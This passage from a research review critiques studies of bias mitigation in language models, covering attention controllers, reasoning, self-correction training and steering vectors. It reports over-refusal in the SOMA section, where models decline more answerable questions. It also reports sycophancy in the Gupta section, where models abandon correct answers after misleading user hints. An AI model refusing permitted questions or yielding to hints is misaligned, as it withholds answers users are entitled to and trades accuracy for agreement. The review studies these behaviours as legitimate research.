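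The networks contain knowledge but no process for choosing between kinds of knowledge, as Abramski and colleagues acknowledge. A model might have excellent definitions and never use them to correct an association, or it might correct associations well by some other means. The study gives little reason to add a controller, though it suggests that a small model's own definitions are not always less biased than its associations, so a controller that relied on them would not always reduce bias.

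### Two designs for a controller

Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, put a controller inside the attention mechanism. They took the idea from attention schema theory, according to which the brain controls its attention by means of a simplified model of it. ASAC takes the attention scores before the softmax, compresses them, and replaces the result with the nearest entry in a learned list of patterns. It then expands that entry back to full size and adds it to the original scores:

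A = softmax(S + Ŝ), where S = QKᵀ / √d_k

Here Ŝ is the reconstruction of S. The loss is the ordinary task loss plus a penalty for poor reconstruction and for deviating from the stored patterns.

Saxena and colleagues tested ASAC mainly on image classification, where models with the module learned faster and were usually more accurate. In one experiment, which resembles a change of instructions, the same picture of dots could come with either of two questions, whether the dots formed an equilateral triangle or whether most of them were in the upper half. The module raised accuracy from 78.7% to 96.7%. The improvement was much smaller in most of the other multi-task experiments, such as from 96.8% to at most 97.4% for questions about handwritten digits.

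The language experiments added ASAC to the last layer of DistilBERT and tested it on GLUE. Accuracy rose from 58.7% to 62.4% on RTE and by less than a point on the other tasks. According to the paper, the comparison model's last layer started from random weights, while the model with ASAC kept its pretrained weights in every layer. If so, the comparison favours ASAC.

None of the main experiments measured social bias, and nothing in the loss would train ASAC to reduce it. The module learns whatever attention patterns help with the training task. On Waterbirds, where the background nearly always predicts the type of bird, attending to the background would lower the loss, so the module could strengthen the very association it was supposed to override.

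*SOMA*, by Qian, Shi and colleagues (2026), works from outside the model and separates monitoring from control. A fast second model called Jev reads the reasoning of a slower model about every 256 tokens and gives a probability p that a certain statement is true of it. For unanswerable questions, the statement is that the reasoning has noticed missing or contradictory information but is still trying to reach a definite answer. The controller adds up the evidence:

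E ← max(0, E + log(p / (1 − p)))

A probability above 0.5 raises E and one below 0.5 lowers it. The first time E rises above zero, SOMA inserts a reminder into the reasoning and resets E. If E then reaches a threshold, SOMA ends the reasoning and steers the answer.

Suppose the threshold is 1.5 and every check gives p = 0.7, which adds about 0.85 to E. The first check triggers the reminder, and two more bring E to 1.69 and trigger the takeover. If the check after the reminder gives 0.3 instead, E stays at zero and the model continues. A single false alarm therefore leads only to a reminder, which the model does not have to follow.

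Qian and colleagues tested SOMA on two reasoning models with 8 billion parameters. When the models kept rechecking a finished answer, SOMA shortened their output by 36% and 16% without lowering average accuracy. Qwen3 8B declined to answer 70.5% of unanswerable questions without SOMA and 87.2% with it, while a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 went from 38.2% to 59.4%. But the models also declined more of the questions they could have answered, rising from 2.4% to 8.0% for Qwen3 and from 2.1% to 4.8% for the DeepSeek model. On a smaller set of unanswerable questions, reminders alone made little difference, with Qwen3 going from 72% to 74% and the DeepSeek model from 36% to 32%, so nearly all the improvement came from the takeovers.

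Neither test involved social bias, although ambiguous BBQ questions also lack enough information to answer. A version for bias would need a statement such as "the reasoning has assumed something about a person because of the person's group". It would also have the same problem of excessive refusals. SOMA can only detect what the model writes down, so it would miss a stereotype that affects the answer without appearing in the reasoning. The detector in FairSteer reads internal vectors instead.

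### Whether reasoning already does the job

If slow thinking corrects fast associations, step-by-step reasoning might serve as the controller without an added module. When Han and colleagues compared prompts for DiffHeads, reasoning greatly reduced unfair answers, which suggests that it could. Apsel and Jones tested the idea on Bai and colleagues' word-association task, using 15 stereotypes and 50 runs for each. As before, a score of 0 means no bias and 1 is the maximum.

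| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and o3 | 0.413 | 0.130 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.589 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.519 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.462 | 0.461 |

Reasoning cut the score by more than two thirds in the first two rows and barely changed it in the others. The result for Claude is the most informative, because Apsel and Jones switched reasoning on and off in the same model. For OpenAI they compared two different models, and for Llama they only added an instruction to think step by step.

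Apsel and Jones then repeated the test with words that have no connection to social groups. "Cause" is neutral but often appears near words such as "damage", and "restore" near words such as "health". Reasoning did not significantly weaken these associations in any model. A general process for overriding associations should have weakened them as well as the social ones, so Apsel and Jones suggest that reasoning brings out values the models learned in training. This would also explain why reasoning greatly reduced the association between race and guilt but barely affected the one between skin tone and pleasantness. "Dark" and "light" have many meanings unrelated to people, and a model may not treat them as referring to people, much as Sun, Mao and colleagues found with "black" and "white".

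On multiple-choice tests, step-by-step reasoning helped some models and harmed others. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on ambiguous questions about gender, to which the correct answer was always "unknown". It rewrote StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs in this format and added SocioEconomicQA, a newer test of stereotypes about wealth and status. The table shows the percentage of correct answers without and with step-by-step reasoning.

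| Model | BBQ | SocioEconomicQA | StereoSet | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43.2 → 76.1 | 22.1 → 31.3 | 32.2 → 40.4 | 45.8 → 48.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 → 94.8 | 64.7 → 79.5 | 59.6 → 59.6 | 69.1 → 83.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98.5 → 97.3 | 95.3 → 92.6 | 81.6 → 74.5 | 70.6 → 74.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.9 → 99.9 | 97.1 → 92.6 | 78.4 → 69.0 | 92.0 → 90.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 97.2 → 98.8 | 85.1 → 68.1 | 63.9 → 63.9 | 78.2 → 76.7 |

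Llama and Mistral improved on nearly every test. QwQ, the only one of the five trained specifically for reasoning, lost 17 points on SocioEconomicQA. Its StereoSet accuracy stayed the same, but its wrong answers leaned twice as strongly towards the stereotype.

Pearman and colleagues also compared attention to the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical options in three Qwen-based models. When a model chose one of these options, certain clusters of heads attended more to that option, and when it chose "unknown", their attention was balanced. Reasoning made attention more balanced overall. The researchers then trained probes to predict the model's choice from its internal vectors. Most probes succeeded with and without reasoning, even in layers where the heads showed little preference. From this, they conclude that the bias remains embedded in the model.

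This conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports. The probes predicted which answer the model would choose, and a model that is about to answer "unknown" must encode that choice somehow, even if it has no bias left. A better test would probe for the stereotype itself when the model answers "unknown". The attention results have a similar weakness, since a head may attend to an option because the model has already selected it.

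The reasoning texts suggest another limit, which is that the models had probably seen the older tests and learned how to answer them. Three of the researchers labelled 257 of the texts by hand and trained classifiers to label another 27,308. Openly biased statements appeared only in answers to SocioEconomicQA, the one dataset published after the models' training data ended, though its different subject could explain part of the contrast. Some reasoning about ambiguous BBQ questions also contained text from the disambiguated versions.

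### Noticing a stereotype and following it anyway

In *Self-Debias*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can correct a stereotype in the middle of their reasoning. They forced a model to begin with a biased step, such as reasoning that chief executives must be dominant and so the male candidate is suitable, and let it continue. In 11.8% to 32.6% of cases, the model wrote a word such as "Wait" or "But", which Feng and colleagues count as a sign that it had noticed the bias. It usually still went on to justify the stereotype. Counting such words is a rough measure, since "but" can introduce any objection. However, the low accuracy in these cases shows that the answer rarely changed even when the model wrote one.

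Models also make this kind of error without a forced beginning, though less often than the experiment might suggest. Qwen3 8B got 89 of 1,000 ordinary BBQ questions wrong, and 26 of those errors (29.2%) involved reasoning based on a stereotype. Asking four models to review and correct their finished answers lowered their average scores across eight tests of fairness and general ability by 6.5 to 13.5 points.

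Feng and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3 8B to correct itself. It first learned from pairs of biased and corrected answers. The next stage compared a good and a bad continuation of the same reasoning, leaving the earlier steps alone:

r = β log [π(good) / π₀(good)] − β log [π(bad) / π₀(bad)]

Here π is the probability that the model being trained gives a continuation, π₀ is the probability from a fixed reference model, and β is a constant. Training raises r, which makes the good continuation more likely relative to the bad one. An extra term rewards similar values of r across examples, so the model can't do well by improving only on the easy ones. In the last stage, the model generated its own corrections for 5,000 unlabelled questions and learned from the ones where its final attempts agreed.

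The average score rose from 77.5 to 81.7, and errors on the 1,000 BBQ questions fell from 89 to 26, six of which involved stereotyped reasoning. Most of the improvement came in the first stage, which raised the average to 80.6. Asking the trained model to review its answers now improved the score, but only by 0.4 points. The training data included 10,000 BBQ examples, so the BBQ result is weak evidence of a general ability to override stereotypes. Results on tests outside the training data were mixed. Scores rose from 68.8 to 71.2 on CrowS-Pairs and from 52.2 to 65.8 on a test based on credit decisions, but stayed at about 72 on one based on online comments. Feng and colleagues got these results without adding any part to the transformer.

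## Whether a correction carries over to other tasks, biases and models

Feng and colleagues' self-correcting model became fairer on a test based on credit decisions but not on one based on online comments. Other corrections could be just as uneven, because researchers usually develop and test them on one kind of question. An edit developed on sentences about nurses and doctors might carry over to another task, such as predicting who will repay a loan, or to another type of bias, such as religious stereotypes. It might also carry over to another prompt format, such as multiple choice instead of free text, or to another model. Carrying over in one of these ways is only weak evidence that the edit will carry over in the others.

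### From child infections to reoffending

In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) moved steering vectors between two unrelated tasks. They used TabPFN v2, a 12-layer transformer that reads a table of examples with known outcomes and predicts the outcome for a new row. Its weights stay the same from task to task. The first task was to estimate whether a child under two has a urinary tract infection, using seven facts about each of 1,686 children, including whether the child is Black. The second was to predict whether a defendant in Florida would reoffend within two years, using six facts about each of 6,172 defendants, including whether the person is African-American.

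For each record they made a copy with a different race and measured how far the prediction moved:

unfairness = average of |P(outcome, race changed) − P(outcome, original)|

Some copies differ only in the race column. In others, Llama 3 8B also adjusted any columns it classified as dependent on race. The steering vector is the difference between layer 10's outputs for the original records and for the copies, scaled to length 1. During a prediction, the method multiplies this vector by 75 and adds the result to the layer's output.

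Anderson and colleagues tried four vectors, one for each combination of task and kind of copy, on both tasks. The table shows the change in unfairness, then the change in accuracy.

| Source of the vector | Infection task | Reoffending task |
|---|---|---|
| Infection, race column only | −0.154 / −0.055 | −0.089 / −0.043 |
| Reoffending, race column only | −0.125 / −0.010 | +0.165 / −0.025 |
| Infection, other columns adjusted | −0.021 / 0 | −0.018 / −0.020 |
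| Reoffending, other columns adjusted | −0.088 / 0 | −0.046 / −0.006 |

Unfairness fell in seven of the eight settings, including all four in which the vector came from the other task. It rose only when a vector from the reoffending task was applied to that same task, though that vector had reduced unfairness slightly at strengths up to about 40.

Anderson and colleagues suggest that layer 10 holds a representation of race that both tasks share. If so, a vector should usually work best on the task it came from, but both reoffending vectors reduced unfairness more in the infection task than in the reoffending task. In the infection task, one of them reduced unfairness about four times as much as the corresponding infection vector did (0.088 versus 0.021).

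The layer search gives another reason for doubt. Switching off layer 10 reduced unfairness by only 1.6%, the largest effect of any layer. Layer 9 accounted for 1.3% and no other layer for more than 0.4%, so the effects of all twelve add up to less than 7%. Several layers may carry the same information, as D'Souza suggested for stereotypes in language models. Steering after layer 10 can still have a large effect because the residual stream there contains everything the earlier layers have added. The same vector might work about as well one layer earlier.

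It is also unclear how adding a vector makes the two predictions more alike. If the same vector is added to the original record and its copy, as the formula suggests, the difference between them at that layer doesn't change. Suppose the two records have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and steering adds (9, 0) to both. The results are (10, 0) and (9, 1), which are as far apart as before. But if a later step rescales each vector to length 1, the distance shrinks from 1.41 to 0.11. Adding a large vector in many other directions would have a similar effect on either task, even if the direction had nothing to do with race. A comparison with random vectors would test this, but Anderson and colleagues don't report one.

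The accuracy figures can't rule it out either, since accuracy changes only when a prediction crosses the threshold between the two outcomes. If steering moved one child's estimated risk from 20% to 30% and another's from 45% to 35%, neither prediction would cross a 50% threshold, but the estimates would be less useful to a doctor. AUROC would reveal such a loss if the order of the children's risks changed, but the paper reports it only for the unsteered model. The study also tests only one tabular model, so it is weak evidence about language models.

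### From stereotype questions to decisions about people

Arzaghi, Farashah and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, asked whether a language model makes fairer decisions after it has unlearned stereotypes. Their method, FACU, retrains all the model's weights and so is neither an attention edit nor an added module. It learns from SocioEconomicQA questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan, with "women" and "men" as the options. The loss is

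loss = λ₁ log p(stereotype) − λ₂ log p(opposite) + λ₃ [p(stereotype) − p(opposite)]² + λ₄ KL

The first two terms make the stereotypical answer less likely and the opposite answer more likely. The third brings the two probabilities closer together, and the last keeps the model close to the original on neutral prompts. Without the third term, Gemma 2 went from favouring the stereotype with 81% probability to favouring the opposite with 100% probability.

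Arzaghi and colleagues then fine-tuned the corrected and uncorrected models to predict employment, income above $50,000 and credit risk from written descriptions of people. The table compares the gap between the two answers to the stereotype questions with two measures of fairness in these predictions. The "rate gap" is the difference between men and women in how often the model predicts a positive outcome, and the "error gap" is the difference between the model's error rates for men and women.

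| Model | Stereotype gap | Income, rate gap | Income, error gap | Credit, rate gap | Credit, error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.560 → 0.059 | 0.308 → 0.303 | 0.300 → 0.280 | 0.050 → 0.118 | 0.130 → 0.240 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.614 → 0.092 | 0.313 → 0.303 | 0.315 → 0.280 | 0.107 → 0.078 | 0.221 → 0.167 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.418 → 0.029 | 0.342 → 0.331 | 0.399 → 0.362 | 0.138 → 0.070 | 0.214 → 0.109 |

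The stereotype gap fell by 85% to 93%, but the rate gap for income fell by only 2% to 3%. Most of the income gap probably comes from the income records, which teach the model the pattern again when it trains on them after unlearning the stereotype. A plain logistic regression, which has no stereotypes from text, had a gap of 0.326 on the same data.

Across all three tasks, 23 of 27 fairness measures improved and four got worse. Llama's credit decisions worsened most, with the rate gap more than doubling. The credit dataset is small, so chance may partly explain both that result and Phi-3's large improvements on the same data. When the language models stayed frozen and only supplied vectors to a logistic regression, 24 of 27 measures improved.

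Arzaghi and colleagues report significant improvements in the rate gap and the error gap (p = 0.019 for each). Their test counts how many of the nine comparisons improved, so a change from 0.075 to 0.073 counts as much as one from 0.138 to 0.070. The comparisons also share three models and three datasets, so they aren't independent. The results suggest that the correction carries over weakly to decisions. A model retrained on unrelated questions would show how much of the change came from unlearning stereotypes.

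FACU also lowered gender bias on BBQ and CrowS-Pairs, two tests it had not trained on. Combining FACU with counterfactual data augmentation of the decision records significantly improved all three fairness measures. This makes sense if some of the bias comes from the language model and some from the records.

### Correcting one bias and measuring four

Evidence on other types of bias is mixed. Islam and colleagues' BiasGym lowered scores for stereotypes it had not used to choose the heads, while Jahan's ROBIN raised scores in some StereoSet categories and lowered them in others. In a more systematic study, *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) corrected gender, race, religion or profession bias in ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, and measured all four biases on StereoSet after each correction.

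They compared four methods. "Logit steering" subtracts a bias direction from the output of the model's second-to-last layer. "Activation patching" here makes the same subtraction in the last five layers, although the term usually means swapping internal states. BiasEdit trains small networks to change the weights of one layer. The fourth method is prompting the model to avoid the bias.

| Method | Runs in which the target's stereotype score fell |
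|---|---|
| BiasEdit | 72.5% |
| Prompt | 45.0% |
| Activation patching | 42.5% |
| Logit steering | 35.0% |

Each method had 40 runs. An edit that changed scores at random would lower the score in about half of them, so BiasEdit is the only method that clearly did better than chance. But it had an advantage, because it was trained on examples from StereoSet, the same benchmark used to test it. A lower score also isn't always better. The ideal score is 50, but a fall from 48 to 40 would count as a success.

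Part of the problem may be that, for both subtraction methods, Chand and colleagues computed the bias direction from the model's final layer and then removed it from earlier layers, where the same information may lie along a different direction. Computing a separate direction for each layer might have worked better.

The paper measured side effects with icat, a score that combines the stereotype score with language ability. Icat improved significantly for the targeted bias in 20.6% of runs. For the other three biases, it worsened significantly in 31.5% of tests. That rate is high enough to matter, but it falls short of the "majority of experimental runs" mentioned in the paper's conclusion.

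A lower icat doesn't always mean more bias, because icat also falls when language modelling gets worse. If the stereotype score stays at 60 and the language modelling score falls from 90 to 80, icat drops from 72 to 64. Chand and colleagues also plot changes in the stereotype score alone, and find many runs in which the target bias improved and another got worse. Some of these changes may be noise. The largest side effects, good and bad, were in religion, which has only 78 test items, so one item moves the score by 1.3 points. An apparent improvement in another bias can also come from damage to the model's language ability, as in one BiasEdit run where another bias fell sharply while the language modelling score dropped by more than 20%.

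### The same bias in another prompt format

Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025), in *Bias after Prompting*, compared two ways of asking a model whom a pronoun refers to in WinoBias sentences. The first compared the probabilities the model gave to the two occupations when continuing a text. The second was a multiple-choice question. For each occupation, they measured how much more often the model chose it when the sentence contained "he" rather than "she". Selection bias is the average size of this difference over 40 occupations.

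The pattern across occupations was nearly the same in both formats, with a correlation of at least 0.94 in Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B, Falcon 40B and Mistral 7B. The size of the bias could still differ. On sentences with only one correct reading, Llama 3 8B's selection bias fell from 27.7% to 7.3% when the question became multiple choice. The correlation stayed high because the occupations the model associated with men and with women hardly changed.

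Correlations on BBQ also reached 0.99, but some are weak evidence. The correlation for age comes from only two groups, old and not old, with five repetitions. If the repetitions agree closely, the points form two clusters, and a line will fit them well even if the bias is much smaller in one format. The correlation therefore shows that the bias kept its direction, but not that it kept its size.

If the same attention heads produce the association in both formats, one edit might correct it in both. Some evidence for this comes from Mistral 7B, where attention hardly differed between the formats. Sivakumar and colleagues selected the heads whose attention to occupations and pronouns differed most between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical pairs, and replaced those heads' outputs with averages. The accuracy columns cover sentences with one correct reading, and all figures are percentages.

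| Heads replaced | Accuracy, answer fits stereotype | Accuracy, answer conflicts with it | Selection bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 73.6 | 34.1 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 79.3 | 31.5 |
| 5 | 97.7 | 84.9 | 27.8 |
| 10 | 96.5 | 84.1 | 27.0 |
| 20 | 96.1 | 78.9 | 31.0 |

Replacing ten heads raised the model's accuracy on anti-stereotypical sentences by ten percentage points without lowering it on the others. Simply damaging the model would be unlikely to produce this result, although there is no comparison with replacing random heads. Replacing twenty heads undid more than half of the reduction in bias, perhaps because some of the additional heads help to identify the right person.

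However, all these results come from plain continuation. The study shows that the bias also appears in multiple choice but doesn't test the edit there. Such a test would first need a reliable multiple-choice baseline. The printed multiple-choice results for Mistral without examples in the prompt are identical to those for Llama 3 8B in every column, so one set is probably a copying error.

### Another model

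A list of heads from one model is useless in another because heads are numbered arbitrarily. Steering vectors have the same problem. In *CogBias*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) computed vectors for several biases in Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. The average cosine similarity between the two models' vectors was 0.01, so they were almost at right angles. Classifiers that recognised biased prompts from one model's vectors did no better than chance on the other's.

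Most of these are cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgement, such as a model raising its estimate after seeing an irrelevant high number. The study divides the biases into four families: errors in judging probabilities, sensitivity to how information is presented, a preference for the first answer in a list, and errors about social groups and evidence, the only family that includes stereotypes.

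Huang and colleagues conclude that each model represents these biases in its own way, but a similarity near zero between two models' bias directions would be expected even if they represented bias identically, because nothing makes separately trained models use the same coordinates. A better test would first learn from neutral text how one model's vectors correspond to the other's, and then compare the translated directions.

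The procedure for finding a correction can carry over more easily than the correction itself. Jahan's procedure narrowed the pronoun gap in all four models. Chand and colleagues had less success. Averaged over their methods and targets, stereotype scores rose after correction in Gemma 2B, DeepSeek 7B and Qwen 3B, and language ability fell in seven of the ten models. Even the same prompt can have very different effects on different models. Sivakumar and colleagues tried one that first replaces the group words with neutral placeholders. It cut selection bias from 27.8% to 5.7% in Llama 3 8B but only from 28.2% to 18.0% in Falcon 40B.

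### When a correction works on everything

In CogBias, steering made both models less biased, and it hardly mattered which bias the vector came from. Vectors from the same family lowered the bias score (the share of answers that count as biased) by 0.14 on average, and vectors from other families lowered it by 0.13. The biases may share a mechanism, so that weakening it reduces all of them. Alternatively, pushing the model's internal state in almost any direction may make its usual behavior less reliable, including its good behavior.

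Huang and colleagues tested this with 100 random directions of the same length as the learned ones. At the same strength, the learned directions lowered the bias score by 0.116 to 0.130 and the random ones by 0.087 to 0.145. The difference was not significant in any of the eight comparisons, and the random directions did better in three. Directions at right angles to the learned ones gave similar results. Huang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this fits a "general perturbation", but they also describe the learned directions as consistently better, which is inconsistent with their results.

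In their early experiments, correction strengths of 3 to 8 reduced every bias score to zero. But a strength of 0.5 had already cut accuracy on ten elementary questions, such as the capital of France, from 100% to about 7%, and a strength of 1.0 cut it to zero. The bias scores of zero are therefore weak evidence that the correction removed bias.

A model can improve some bias scores by answering at random. In one test, the model chooses between two texts, then chooses again with their order reversed, and counts as biased if it picks whichever text comes first both times. A model that chose at random would do this 25% of the time. The unedited Llama and Qwen scored 56% and 66%, so making their choices random would look like a large improvement.

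The abstract's two main results for Llama, a 26% to 32% reduction in bias and almost no loss of ability, were measured at different strengths. The bias reductions came at strengths of 1.6 to 3.0, while abilities were tested at 0.1, where the bias score fell by only 0.05 to 0.09. In Qwen, the ability tests for two of the families used strengths of about 2, and average accuracy over 25 benchmarks dropped by 19.0 and 10.8 percentage points.

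In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that change a correct answer after a misleading hint, such as a user who favours option C. For each kind of hint, they computed a steering vector as the difference between the model's average internal vector on questions where it gave in and its average on questions where it resisted. They tested each steering vector on a dataset they had not used to compute it.

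Subtracting the vector restored the correct answer in 7% to 20% of the cases where the model had given in to the hint. A random vector of the same strength did so in under 5%, and the learned vectors were 4 to 31 times as effective, depending on the model. Gupta and colleagues chose strengths that left at least 90% of the correct answers correct. They used only one random vector for each dataset and type of hint, so the comparison is less thorough than the one in CogBias. However, merely disturbing the model is less likely to improve this measure than many bias scores, because the edited model has to give the right answer rather than just stop giving the biased one.

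Qwen's directions for different kinds of hint overlapped considerably, but Llama's showed no significant overlap. In Llama, the direction for a user's suggested answer pointed partly the opposite way from the direction for a false earlier answer attributed to the model, although both hints can lead the model to repeat an answer it has just seen.

### A test to tell correction from disturbance

A suitable test could start with a correction for the link between gender and occupation, such as ROBIN's. Researchers would choose the heads, directions and strength using one set of questions and then leave them unchanged. They would then apply the edit while changing the task, prompt format and type of bias one at a time. They would set the answer options in advance: one that follows the stereotype, one that goes against it, "unknown" and a nonsense answer.

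They would compare the edit with at least 100 random edits to the same heads. These should change the residual stream by the same average amount, because removing a random direction often removes much less of a head's output than removing a learned one. The quantity to report for each test is

excess = fall in bias with the learned edit − average fall with the random edits

Suppose an edit trained to reduce gender bias lowers it by 12 points and religious bias by 11, while random edits lower both by 11. The trained edit then outperforms random edits by only 1 point on gender and 0 on religion, so training added almost no correction that could carry over. Comparing the trained edit's two reductions without subtracting the effect of random edits would misleadingly imply that 92% of the correction carried over to religion.

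The two explanations make different predictions:

| Test | Specific correction | General disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Gender and occupation, new task or prompt format | Bias falls more than with random edits | Bias falls about as much as with random edits |
| Word pairs unrelated to people, such as "cause" and "damage" | Association hardly changes | Association weakens |
| Sentences that state the person's gender | Pronouns stay correct | More pronouns are wrong |
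| Questions with one correct answer that conflicts with the stereotype | Correct answer becomes more likely | All answers, including nonsense, become more equally likely |
| The same edit with its sign reversed | Bias rises | Bias falls again |

Religious stereotypes are not in the table because a real correction may or may not affect them. If the excess is clearly above zero for both gender and religion while unrelated word pairs stay the same, the two biases probably share a mechanism. If it is above zero only for gender, the edit is specific to gender. Results on the original questions alone can't show which is true, as with the heads that failed Quirke's transfer test.

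Reversing the sign of the correction is probably the easiest check. For a steering vector, this means adding the vector instead of subtracting it, and for ROBIN it means doubling the component along the bias directions instead of removing it. For a second model, researchers would repeat the whole procedure with new heads, directions and random edits, because only the method can be expected to carry over.

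The test also needs enough questions. Huang and colleagues compared learned and random directions using 50 questions per family, so a single answer changed the score by two percentage points. Their learned directions beat the random ones by only about 0.7 points on average, a difference far too small to detect with 50 questions.
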